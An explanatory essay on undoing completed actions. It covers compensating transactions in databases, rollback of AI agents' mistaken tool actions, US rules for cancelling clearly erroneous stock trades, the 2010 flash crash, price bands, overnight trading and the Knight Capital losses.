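# Undoing harmful actions after the fact: cancelled trades, chargebacks, clawbacks, blockchain forks and the actions of AI agents

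## What it takes to undo an action

A reversal is any later step that someone takes to remove the effect of a completed action. Stock exchanges cancel trades made at absurd prices, card networks take payments back from shops, and courts order people to return money they have received. The users of one blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, changed its rules to return stolen funds. Reversals now also matter for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to edit files, send messages and move money, because some of their actions are wrong.

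An operator can keep a log of what an agent did, when it happened, and who did it. With a complete log, the operator can prove that the agent did harm, but the log doesn't undo the harm. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works relevant to agents that carry information from one session to the next. They found more work on accumulating and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it. Rollback, the return to an earlier state, is the rarest capability in the life cycle they trace. They describe their collection as a map and not a census, so it is decent evidence of what researchers study but weak evidence of what companies use.

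Resetting the agent does not help much either. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into the information it has gathered, which an operator can always roll back to an earlier point, and the changes it has made to the world, which an operator can only partly undo. If an operator resets an agent to the moment before it sent an email, the agent has no record of the email, but the recipient has still read it.

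An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A hotel's front desk uses an AI agent to tidy its reservations. On Tuesday morning a clerk asks the agent to remove duplicate bookings, and at 10:02 it cancels a valid one, a prepaid room for Friday night.

If the clerk notices at 10:05, she reopens the booking with the same room, night and price. This is restoration, which puts the earlier state back exactly. If she notices on Thursday, after the hotel has sold the room to a second traveller, she can find the guest a room in another hotel nearby and refund the prepayment. This is compensation, a further action that brings about an acceptable equivalent without restoring the earlier state. If nobody notices until Saturday, the guest has turned up late on Friday, found no room, and slept somewhere else. The hotel can still refund the full amount, but that doesn't undo the guest's night.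 The harm that remains after a reversal has done what it was meant to do is the residue.

Three more terms concern time. The reversal window is the period after an action during which someone can still reverse it, and it can differ by type of reversal. In the hotel's case, the window for restoration closes when the second traveller books, while the window for compensation stays open for weeks, though the hotel has less and less to offer. Reliance is what other people do on the strength of an action before anyone reverses it. The second traveller, for example, saw a free room, booked it, and perhaps bought a train ticket. Finality is the point after which a transaction's own rules no longer let anyone cancel it, as when a hotel accepts cancellations until Wednesday and none from Thursday on. Compensation may still be possible after a transaction is final, since the hotel can always choose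 to send the guest a new payment.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint that sorts agents' actions into classes from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), gives three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action. The principal, the party whose powers are in question, must already be able to write that state back without another person's intervention. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

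They add that an audit log may satisfy the requirement of a saved state without satisfying either of the others. It does so only if someone designed it to record the old values as well as the actions. Suppose the hotel's log has the line "booking 4417 cancelled by agent, 10:02" and the reservation system deletes cancelled bookings. The line is a complete and accurate record of the action, but the clerk cannot tell from it which room the guest had or what he paid.

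A good log is not enough to undo an action without authority over the system involved. The hotel clerk controls the reservation system and can reopen the booking herself. If the agent worked for a travel agency instead, the agency could use the same log to show the hotel that the cancellation was a mistake, but it could not restore the booking without the hotel's agreement. The hotel might agree, or it might quote Tuesday's higher price, and the log could influence that decision only as evidence.

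What outsiders have done is harder still to undo, because much of it isn't in the log. Suppose the reservation system emails the guest a cancellation notice at 10:02, and he books another hotel at 10:04. When the clerk reopens the original booking at 10:05, the guest has two rooms, one of which he may be unable to cancel. The hotel's records don't show the other booking, and its database is identical to what it was at 10:00, so the clerk has every reason to think she has finished.

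This requirement is arguably too strict. A guest who reads the notice, ignores it, and gets a correction three minutes later has lost almost nothing, even though an outside party has seen the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi partly accept this objection. When a notification is only incidental to a change, they classify the action by whether someone can recover the change itself, and they say that the line between an intended disclosure and an incidental notice needs clearer guidance. For a person carrying out a reversal, it seems safer to keep the strict wording and ask what each outsider did with the news, which is sometimes nothing.

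Restoring a saved state can also do damage. If the clerk writes Tuesday morning's reservations back over the system on Thursday, the guest gets his room back but the second traveller loses hers. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat protecting later, legitimate changes as a separate requirement, having seen old copies of files overwrite a colleague's newer work.

### Compensating transactions

When restoration fails, someone has to work out what would make up for the action. Database researchers have thought about this problem for longer than anyone who works on AI agents. In a database, a transaction is a group of operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Until the transaction commits, which makes its results permanent, the database can undo it using a log of old values. Other transactions wait in the meantime. The wait is short for a bank transfer that takes a fraction of a second,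 but a job that runs for hours holds on to database resources and delays shorter transactions.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting the long job into a sequence of smaller transactions, each of which commits by itself, so that other work can run in between. They called such a sequence a saga. The system guarantees that either all the steps finish or it runs compensating transactions to amend the part that did. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, spell out the order. A saga has steps T₁ to Tₙ, and each step Tᵢ except the last has a compensating transaction CTᵢ. If the saga aborts after step k, the full run is

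T₁ T₂ … Tₖ CTₖ … CT₂ CT₁

with the compensations in reverse. The last step needs no partner because once it commits, the whole saga has succeeded.

In the hotel example, suppose the desk wants to move a guest to a partner hotel. It would reserve a room there, pay the deposit, and then release the guest's old room. If the release fails, the desk gets the deposit back before cancelling the new reservation, because otherwise it would be asking for a refund on a reservation that no longer exists. The release comes last because it is the hardest step to undo, since someone else might take the room. At the end of the saga it never needs to be undone, because no later step can fail.

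A compensating transaction undoes a step "from a semantic point of view", as Chrysanthis and Ramamritham put it, but does not necessarily restore the earlier database. Refunding a deposit, for example, leaves both a payment and a refund in the accounts. This difference often doesn't matter. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) works out when it does, using the example of an airline. A flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are taken, and the airline has so far refused ten requests. One customer reserves the last five seats. Another asks for three, and the system refuses because the flight is full. The airline then cancels the first customer's reservation because it was a mistake.

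| Moment | Seats reserved | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| After the reservation of five seats | 100 | 10 |
| After the request for three seats | 100 | 11 |
| After the cancellation of the five seats | 95 | 11 |
| For comparison: only the request for three seats | 98 | 10 |

The cancellation worked as intended, but the second customer still has no seats on a plane that has room. Korth and colleagues call a compensation sound if the final state is the one that the dependent transactions (those that read the data between the mistake and the compensation) would have produced alone. In symbols, X(S) = Y(S), where S is the starting state, X is the history with the mistake, the dependent transactions and the compensation, and Y is a history of the dependent transactions only. The airline's history is not sound, but they still call it "intuitively acceptable".

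They also prove that compensation leaves no trace if every operation of the compensating transaction commutes with every operation of the dependent ones, which means that the order in which they run makes no difference. On a half-empty plane, adding five bookings, adding three and subtracting five gives the same result in any order, so the mistake vanishes. On a nearly full plane, the system refused the request for three seats because of the count at that moment, and subtracting five later does not change an answer that someone has already received. This is about the smallest possible example of reliance turning into residue. In the hotel's case, the reverse happened, and the agent's mistake meant that the second traveller was told yes when she should have been told no.

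It is also not always obvious what a compensating transaction should contain. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may have led the shop to reorder from its supplier and to put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy, not anything in the database, determines whether the customer gets cash or store credit, and whether the shop cancels the supplier order and takes the customer off the list.

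Compensation is harder to arrange for AI agents. A developer can write compensations for a fixed sequence of steps, but an agent often picks its next step as it goes, so no one knows the sequence beforehand. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles this by logging every tool call. In its example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but then fails to get a car, so the user has paid for a trip that cannot happen. When a call fails, the software tries it again, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes back through the log and calls the tool that compensates for each completed action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", using the confirmation reference that the airline returned at booking. The log supplies the order of the steps and the details that each compensating call needs, but the reversal still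 depends on the airline offering a way to cancel.

When the software finds no compensating tool for an action, it treats the action as having had no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. An operator could then get a report of a clean rollback even though a text message had gone out to the guest. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat an action as irreversible if their classifier does not recognise it. That will sometimes be a nuisance, but it seems better than wrongly assuming that an action had no side effects.

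A larger mismatch is that sagas start compensating when something fails, and in the hotel's case nothing failed. The agent called the cancellation tool, the tool worked, and the log shows a success. Korth and colleagues call such a transaction "committed erroneously", meaning that the system detected no problem at the time and the error came to light later for reasons outside it. The software of Perera and colleagues can also look for errors of meaning, if the user has written instructions describing them. Otherwise somebody has to notice the mistake. Undoing a cancellation is also harder than undoing a booking, because a hotel can nearly always accept a cancellation but can rebook a cancelled room only if it is free.

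Zhai and colleagues argue that even a more capable agent could not escape these costs. Once an agent has booked a ticket with a cancellation fee, they say, no planner can avoid the fee, and once it has taken an action that has no compensation, nothing will fully satisfy a user who wanted a different outcome. The proof is short because they define a compensable action as one without an exact inverse and give its compensation a cost above zero. The result mainly clarifies that effort helps in the tools and the order of steps. Tool builders can add cancel functions, and workflow designers can leave irreversible steps until late.

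### The case for finality

If operators made as much reversible as they could, for as long as they could, people could not safely rely on the deals they made. The second traveller, for example, has a confirmation for Friday and a train ticket that she cannot return. If the hotel could cancel any confirmed booking whenever an earlier mistake came to light, neither she nor any other guest could rely much on a confirmation. Guests would then have reason to book two hotels, and the hotels could not tell how many people were coming.

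*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which discusses tools for undoing agents' actions, makes a similar point about sellers. Online merchants may struggle to predict demand if the rate at which customers' orders are undone varies widely, so the firms that would have to do the undoing may resist it. The paper presents this as a likely difficulty but does not measure it. The database literature describes a more exact version of the problem. If one transaction has read another's results, undoing the earlier one means undoing the later one too, along with any that read its results, and so on. Korth and colleagues warn that undoing one transaction can force an uncontrollable number of others to be undone. The standard remedy is to let no transaction read another's results until they are final, and then to treat them as permanent. This makes erroneous transactions permanent too.

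The same paper on agents warns of moral hazard. Developers who can count on an easy rollback have less reason to build good oversight, and users have less reason to watch their agents, while whoever runs the rollback bears the cost of the resulting mistakes. The paper suggests borrowing from insurance and making users pay a premium, a deductible or a share of the cost of each reversal.

But it also gives an example in which the chance of reversal makes a deal possible. Two users might let their agents trade with each other on the condition that the deal is undone if an independent third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other, that is, tricked it out of its safety rules. Without that condition, they might not risk the trade. The difference seems to be whether people know the terms beforehand. The merchants' trouble was with *variable* rates. A traveller can plan around a rule that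 the hotel may cancel until noon on Wednesday, but not around a hotel that may cancel whenever it finds a mistake. The case for finality is therefore mainly a case for a known deadline for reversals, and it is weak at 10:05 on Tuesday, when nobody has relied on anything yet. It doesn't apply to actions that nothing can reverse, such as physically injuring someone.

So anyone who sets up a way of undoing actions has to decide four things before the first mistake. They have to choose who rules on a reversal, which could be the clerk, the manager, or a body that belongs to neither side. They have to set a time limit and decide whether it runs from the action or from its discovery. They need a test for what counts as a mistake, because a guest who never asked for a cancellation and a guest who asked for one and regrets it look alike in the reservation system. They also have to decide who bears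 the cost, which in the hotel's case could be the hotel, the firm that built the agent, the guest, or the second traveller, who simply booked an empty room.

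## Cancelling a mistaken stock trade

US stock markets have written rules on who may cancel a trade, how quickly they must act, and how wrong the price has to be. A trade executes when a buyer's order matches a seller's, but the shares and money change hands only later, on the settlement date. If an official cancels the trade before then, neither side has to return anything. Traders call this breaking or busting a trade.

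Shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges and also off them, through brokers' own systems. Each exchange has a rule on clearly erroneous trades, those so far from the prevailing price that the market may declare them void. Trades off the exchanges fall under *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which US brokers regulate themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, oversees both FINRA and the exchanges.

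### How a review works

A brokerage firm that belongs to an exchange can ask the exchange to review a mistaken trade. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011), a guide for such firms, puts the deadline at 30 minutes after the trade. Private investors can't apply themselves, so a customer who mistypes an order has to get a broker to apply within that time.

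Certain senior FINRA officials, or an officer they designate, may review an off-exchange trade on their own initiative. A firm's request matters only when the firm's own technology has let a trade through outside the price bands, the automatic limits on the price at which a stock may trade. The firm must then certify that the failure was genuine.

A firm that merely regrets a trade has a reason to call it an error. In June 2010 the Nasdaq exchange disclosed settlements with 20 firms, each of which paid $10,000, after examining how they prevented erroneous orders and frivolous requests for review. Under the guidance it enforced, firms were to request reviews only for clear or obvious errors, not as a substitute for running their systems properly. People who write about undoing the actions of AI agents worry about the same moral hazard, which Nasdaq addressed by fining the firms for poor controls.

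A FINRA officer generally has to act within 30 minutes of becoming aware of a mistaken trade. In extraordinary circumstances the officer may take longer, but only until trading starts on the day after the trade. The officer therefore can't cancel an ordinary bad trade that nobody notices until the following afternoon.

A case from 2010 shows why the outer limit needed an exception. According to Bloomberg Law, an error of uncertain origin credited brokerage accounts with ten times the correct number of a class of US Bancorp preferred shares. Traders bought and sold the shares from 16 to 18 June at about $80 each, when the right price was about $800. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) halted trading once the mistake came out. On 23 July it announced that the trades would stand, because its rule required action by the next morning. Four days later it reversed that decision and said it would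 void all three days' trades. It filed an interpretation under which a run of trades based on the same wrong information counts as a single event.

FINRA's rule now has a paragraph for such cases. The officer has to void the whole series by the start of trading on the day after its last trade or, if trading has halted, before it resumes. The percentages below don't apply. But the officer may not void any trade that has reached its settlement date. The US Bancorp trades were more than five weeks old when the NYSE decided to cancel them, so today's FINRA rule would almost certainly have prevented the cancellation.

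### Deciding that a price is wrong

For an ordinary trade, the officer compares its price with a reference price, normally the stock's last sale price on any US market before that trade. The trade is clearly erroneous if the gap reaches a set percentage. During normal market hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern Time, the percentages below apply only to stocks that are not in the price-band plan.

| Reference price or type of event | Normal hours (stocks without price bands) | Outside normal hours |
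|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a stock last sold for $40 and it is now 6 p.m. The threshold is 10%, or $4. A purchase at $44.50, which is 11.25% above the $40 reference price, is void, but a purchase at $43.50, which is 8.75% above it, stands even if the buyer made the same typing mistake.

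Fixed percentages produce some odd results. An evening purchase at $28 stands if the last sale was at $25.00, because the threshold is 20%, but is void if the last sale was at $25.01, because the threshold is then 10%. However, fixed percentages let both sides work out for themselves within seconds whether a trade stands.

They can't always be certain of it, though. When only a few stocks are involved, the officer may also consider things like a system malfunction, a recent trading halt, a stock split or news about the company. If a rival had announced at 5:45 p.m. that it would buy the company for $46 a share, a purchase at $44.50 would be sensible. The officer could take the news into account or choose a different reference price.

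That discretion over individual trades ends when an event involves five or more stocks. With twenty or more, the threshold rises to 30%, or $52 for the $40 stock, so the purchase at $44.50 stands even though the buyer made the same mistake.

FINRA's reason is that so many trades may be affected that "immediate finality is necessary" to keep the market fair and orderly. Someone who has bought shares may resell them within a second, and the next buyer may do the same, so the longer the first trade is in doubt, the more later trades are in doubt too. Database researchers study the same problem, in which undoing one transaction forces others to be undone. FINRA and the exchanges therefore agree on a period to review and on one or more earlier moments from which to take reference prices. They cancel every trade in that period that was at least 30% away from its reference price, and the rest are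 final.

This explains the single cut-off better than it explains the figure of 30%, since a computer could apply a 10% cut-off just as fast. The better argument for a high figure is that when twenty stocks move at once, a price 12% away may not be a mistake. Many people will have traded at that price in good faith because the market really had fallen, and a low cut-off would cancel their trades along with the errors.

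After a ruling, FINRA notifies each party as soon as practicable, and a party harmed by the ruling can generally appeal. Parties cannot appeal rulings that FINRA makes jointly with other self-regulatory bodies such as the exchanges, as it does for the largest events. FINRA tries to match what the exchanges do with similar trades. If an exchange has cancelled trades at about the same price and time, FINRA generally cancels too. If several exchanges had related trades and any of them let its own stand, FINRA lets the trade stand.

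The rule does not compensate the losing side. When the officer voids the purchase at $44.50, the careless buyer escapes a bad deal at the seller's expense. A seller who has already made another trade in reliance on the sale can be left with half a position.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 or 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) includes the report's executive summary.

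Investors were already nervous about European debt when a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The group had set its software to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so as other firms traded faster, the software sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, though the same group had once taken more than five hours to sell that many. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange in Chicago paused trading for five seconds, and the futures price then steadied and began to recover.

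Many individual stocks had not hit bottom yet. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had automated systems that paused when prices lurched. Some firms came back with worse prices, and a significant number withdrew. The remaining sell orders executed against stub quotes, which are offers to trade at absurd prices such as one cent. Market makers posted them to satisfy a duty to quote at all times and did not expect anyone to trade on them. The best bid for Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Sotheby's, the auction house, traded at almost $100,000 a share.

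After the close, the exchanges and FINRA met and agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60% above or below the security's 2:40 p.m. price. The staffs' earlier report, CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), lists the total as 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. The shares in those trades were worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 p.m. prices. Over the preceding five weeks, the exchanges had cancelled an average of about 118 trades, presumably per day. The 20,761 cancelled trades were still a very small number compared with the 7.3 million trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m.

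Nobody trading at 2:47 p.m. could have known that the threshold for cancelling trades would be 60%, because the exchanges and FINRA chose it afterwards. The usual threshold was 10 to 20% when an error affected one or a few stocks. Choosing the threshold after seeing the trades is bound to upset the people it hurts, and traders objected similarly when the London Metal Exchange cancelled nickel trades in 2022.

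The high cut-off left many bad trades in place. Procter & Gamble, the household goods maker, fell from more than $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes and was back above $60 roughly a minute later. The 36% fall was short of the cut-off, so every sale on the way down stood, including any by small investors whose brokers sold automatically once the price dropped to a set level. With today's 30% threshold and the same 2:40 p.m. reference price, the exchanges would have cancelled the sales below about $43.

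The preliminary report gives a rough idea of how much the choice mattered for exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's and which usually track an index. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about 11,100 trades in these funds took place at 60% or more below the 2:40 price, and another 4,340 at 30 to 60% below it. A 30% line would therefore have cancelled about two-fifths more of these low-priced trades. It would also have taken bargains away from more buyers, some of whom had been willing to buy when hardly anyone else was.

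These buyers matter because a collapse stops when someone is prepared to buy. According to the summary reprinted by Can Turtles Fly, firms that had paused on 6 May weighed, among other things, the chance that officials would break their trades and leave them exposed on one side of the market. The staffs concluded that uncertainty about which trades will be broken can affect traders' willingness to keep offering to buy and sell. Many of the people they interviewed also complained that the process behind the 60% cut-off was not transparent.

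A dealer who buys a $40 stock when it is offered at $20 helps to stop its fall. But if the dealer resells at $30 and the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the dealer owes shares it doesn't have, so staying out is safer. Uncertainty about which trades will be cancelled can therefore help to cause bad trades. How much it did so on 6 May is unclear, because the evidence comes from interviews and the firms also feared faulty data, limits on their own losses, overloaded systems, and some catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. The staffs did not try to separate these concerns.

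The large number of cancellations also delayed end-of-day processing at the clearing house for US stocks, which works out what each firm owes. Every firm still met its payments on time the next morning.

### Price bands instead of cancellations

Regulators responded first by making cancellation more predictable. Ten exchanges had adopted rules meant to be clearer only in October 2009. In September 2010 the SEC approved another set, which gave officials less discretion and included provisions for events involving twenty or more securities. But the SEC staff was already thinking about how to prevent the bad trades.

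The crash itself offered some evidence that this could work. The NYSE's system automatically slowed trading in a stock when its price moved too far, and the NYSE had no cancelled trades that day. The preliminary report calls the slowdown the likely explanation, but notes that some people thought it had pushed orders onto other exchanges and made things worse there, and that about 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the NYSE at all. The BATS exchange handled 16.5% of trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. but had only 5.3% of the day's cancelled trades, possibly because it did not refresh its stub quotes. Nasdaq handled 28.8% of trades in the same period and had 59.3% of the cancellations.

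In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual stocks. If a stock moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes on every market. The pause gave people time to think, but it couldn't prevent the bad trade that set it off, and sometimes a single bad trade was enough. Bloomberg Law lists Intel, Citigroup and Cisco among the stocks that exchanges had halted after apparent errors. In November 2010 the SEC approved a ban on stub quotes and required brokers to have controls that catch erroneous orders before they reach a market.

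The exchanges and FINRA then filed a plan in April 2011 for a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a price band for each stock. The plan is still in force, and the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes how it works. The band's upper and lower limits move during the day with the stock's recent price. If the limits for a $40 stock are $38 and $42, and the cheapest seller wants $44.50, an order to buy at whatever price is available does not execute at $44.50.

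There may be a good reason for the price to leave the band. Under the plan, a stock enters a limit state when the best offer falls to the lower limit or the best bid rises to the upper limit. If it is still in that state after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock must pause trading so that buyers and sellers can find a new price.

Once the bands were in place, exchanges had much less need to cancel trades. The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), a notice about a rule it has harmonised with those of other US exchanges, describes reviews as "largely eliminated" during regular hours while the bands are in effect. The bands block trades at extreme prices, and trades inside them are final, apart from a few exceptions.

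Most of the exceptions are for times when the bands failed, such as when they were unavailable, a technical fault let a trade through, or a trade happened after the listing exchange had halted the stock. If the bands were unavailable, the officer uses the percentage that would have set them, and so voids roughly the trades they would have blocked. Other exceptions cover a wrong reference price. If a company splits each $80 share into two but a system still treats $80 as the normal price, a trade at $78 looks fine even though each new share is worth about $40. The officer then works out a new reference price, for example by applying the split to the previous day's close. Some securities are outside the plan and keep the thresholds in the middle column of the table above.

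These rules don't allow a trader to cancel a mistaken trade made at an ordinary price. A trader who means to buy 100 shares at $41 but buys 10,000 cannot undo the purchase under them. Bloomberg Law reports that the general definition of a clearly erroneous trade includes an obvious error in the number of shares, but the numerical test is based only on price. The bands limit how much a mistaken trader can overpay for each share but not how many shares he buys, so a firm can still lose a very large sum at prices that look reasonable, as the US broker Knight Capital did in 2012.

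This seems a fair way to divide the cost, because the person who made the mistake is usually better able to prevent it than the stranger on the other side of the trade. It also lets the stranger resell the shares immediately without worrying that an official will take them back.

### Trading through the night

The bands that settle most of these questions during the day were not designed for overnight trading, which exchanges are about to introduce. Five exchanges, including Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, planned to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on Sunday 6 December 2026. The new session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern Time. As of 3 December, it had not started and the SEC's approval was conditional, according to Walia (2026) in *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies*.

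Some brokers already offered night trading through systems outside the exchanges. According to UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*, which relays a Euronews report, SEC staff put overnight trading at an average of 0.9% of US share volume in August 2026. The average daily volume of overnight trading was 359% higher than a year earlier.

The SEC approved temporary price bands for these hours in August 2026. Unlike the daytime bands, they stay fixed all night. They use two reference prices, the day's official closing price and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. (The National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) gives 7:30, but the SEC's order gives 7:45.) The last sale is included because companies often publish important news after the close. The lower limit is 20% below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes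 at $40 and rises to $42 on evening news, its limits for the night are $32 and $50.40.

For a stock that closes at $1 or more, each limit must also be at least $3 from its reference price. This makes the band wider than 20% for any stock below $15. For a stock at $3 or less, the lower limit is zero or below, so it cannot block any sale.

If a stock's price hits a limit at night, trading doesn't pause automatically. The listing exchange may halt the stock if, for example, orders keep arriving outside the price band, and the halt lasts for the rest of the session. To give buyers and sellers some protection, Nasdaq and NYSE Arca will not accept market orders (orders to trade at whatever price is available) overnight, so customers have to name a price.

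Overnight trades can also be cancelled. FINRA's restriction on reviews applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so an officer can review an off-exchange trade made at 2 a.m. under the ordinary percentages for trades outside normal hours. Each exchange applies its own rule to its own trades. The harmonised rule that the Texas Stock Exchange describes also limits reviews only in regular hours, so the overnight exchanges can presumably review these trades too.

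The next table compares the two protections for a nighttime purchase when the close, the 7:45 p.m. price and the last sale are the same and no other stocks are involved.

| Price beforehand | Purchase is void at or above | Band blocks purchases above |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2.40 | $5.00 |
| $10 | $12.00 | $13.00 |
| $20 | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| $40 | $44.00 | $48.00 |
| $60 | $63.60 | $72.00 |

A purchase of the $40 stock at $44.50 goes through because the price is inside the band, but an officer can then void it. So a night trader can't treat every trade inside the band as final, as a daytime trader usually can. For a $20 stock, the band's limit and the review threshold are the same, so a review adds almost no protection until the price moves. For a $2 stock, the review provides most of the protection.

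The last sale, which is the normal reference price for a review, is also a weaker guide at night because in a quiet stock it may be several hours old. If a company's factory burns down at 1 a.m. and the stock last sold at 9:20 p.m., a sale 15% lower could be a mistake or a fair price. The officer may choose another reference price when there is relevant news. That is sensible, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that traders complained about in 2010, at an hour when few firms are willing to trade.

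The deadline is unclear too. FINRA's outer limit for an ordinary review is the start of trading on the following day. According to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*, the overnight session counts towards the next trading day, so Tuesday's trading begins at 9 p.m. on Monday. If a bad trade happens at 7:30 p.m. on Monday, the officer has 90 minutes if the limit is the start of the overnight session, or 14 hours if it is the regular opening on Tuesday morning. FINRA specifies the start of normal market hours for trades during halts, but not in the rule's general paragraph. It last amended the rule in October 2022, before exchanges had permission to trade through the night.

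## Which trades should stand: Knight Capital in 2012 and London nickel in 2022

US exchanges cancel a trade if its price was far enough from the market price, and the trader's intent makes little difference. On 1 August 2012, this rule left Knight Capital, a brokerage that did about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, with a loss of more than $460 million on trades that nobody there had intended. In March 2022, by contrast, the London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for industrial metals, cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades that the buyers and sellers had intended.

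### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. According to the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers in late July 2012. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reuse the switch that had once turned it on. A technician failed to install it on one server, and nobody checked the installation.

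When the market opened on 1 August, the switch turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy.

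The New York Stock Exchange examined unusual trades in about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six of the smaller ones (Rexrode 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). One of the six, Wizzard Software, had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*.

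The SEC's order against Knight does not cover the cancellations, but the exchanges almost certainly decided them using the 30% threshold for events involving 20 or more stocks. $4.68 is exactly 30% above $3.60, a likely price for Wizzard just after the opening. The SEC approved that threshold in September 2010 as a trial due to end that December, and the exchanges evidently kept it.

Most of Knight's bad trades fell far short of the 30% threshold. Harley-Davidson fell 12%, from $43.23 to $37.84, and Abercrombie & Fitch rose 9%. Knight's total loss was about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. If the software had gone wrong in Harley-Davidson alone, the threshold would have been 5%, and Knight might have had some of those trades cancelled, though perhaps not many. Officials normally compare a trade with the last sale before it, and thousands of small orders can push a price down 12%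 without any one of them looking odd.

The malfunction wasn't grounds for cancelling Knight's trades either. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) let exchanges depart from the usual thresholds if one of their own systems failed, but not if a user's system did.

Knight wanted more trades cancelled, according to *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012), a post by the campaign group Better Markets that cites the Wall Street Journal. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, saw no reason to put a firm at risk because "some knucklehead or series of knuckleheads" made a big mistake (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches*, 2012). He had a point about proportion, because one missed server nearly destroyed the company, while some of the people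 on the other side of its trades got better prices than they would otherwise have had.

Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes across the market, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Cancelling the trades would have taken money from people who could not have known they were trading with a faulty program. It also would not have helped investors who traded with each other that morning at prices Knight had distorted. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by more than 10%.

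Knight's shareholders paid instead. On 6 August investors put in $400 million in exchange for preferred stock convertible into about 267 million shares (Mondo Visione, *Knight Capital Group notice regarding capital infusion transaction and reliance*, 2012). Knight survived, but its existing owners lost about 70% of their stake. It later took a further charge of $143 million for its weaker brand and competitive position (Wagner, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, 2012). The SEC also fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

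### The dealer left with half a position

If an exchange cancels a dealer's purchase after the dealer has resold what it bought, the dealer can lose far more than the profit on the deal. Suppose a program error pushes the price of something down from $70 to $50 for a few minutes. A dealer buys 100 units at $50 and resells them at $51, a profit of $100. The exchange then cancels the purchase but lets the resale stand. The dealer still owes the new buyer 100 units and must buy them at the current price.

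| What happens | Dealer receives | Dealer pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trades stand | $5,100 | $5,000 | $100 profit |
| Exchange cancels the purchase, and the dealer buys again at $70 | $5,100 | $7,000 | $1,900 loss |
| The same, but the price reaches $80 before the dealer can buy | $5,100 | $8,000 | $2,900 loss |
| Exchange changes the purchase price to $70 instead of cancelling | $5,100 | $7,000 | $1,900 loss |
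| Exchange cancels both trades | $0 | $0 | No profit or loss |

In the second row, the dealer is $2,000 worse off than if both trades had stood, which is 100 × ($70 − $50). The original seller gains the same amount, because it gets the units back and can now sell them at $70. The dealer's loss grows with the gap between the mistaken price and the proper one, so cancellation costs innocent dealers most when a price looks most obviously wrong.

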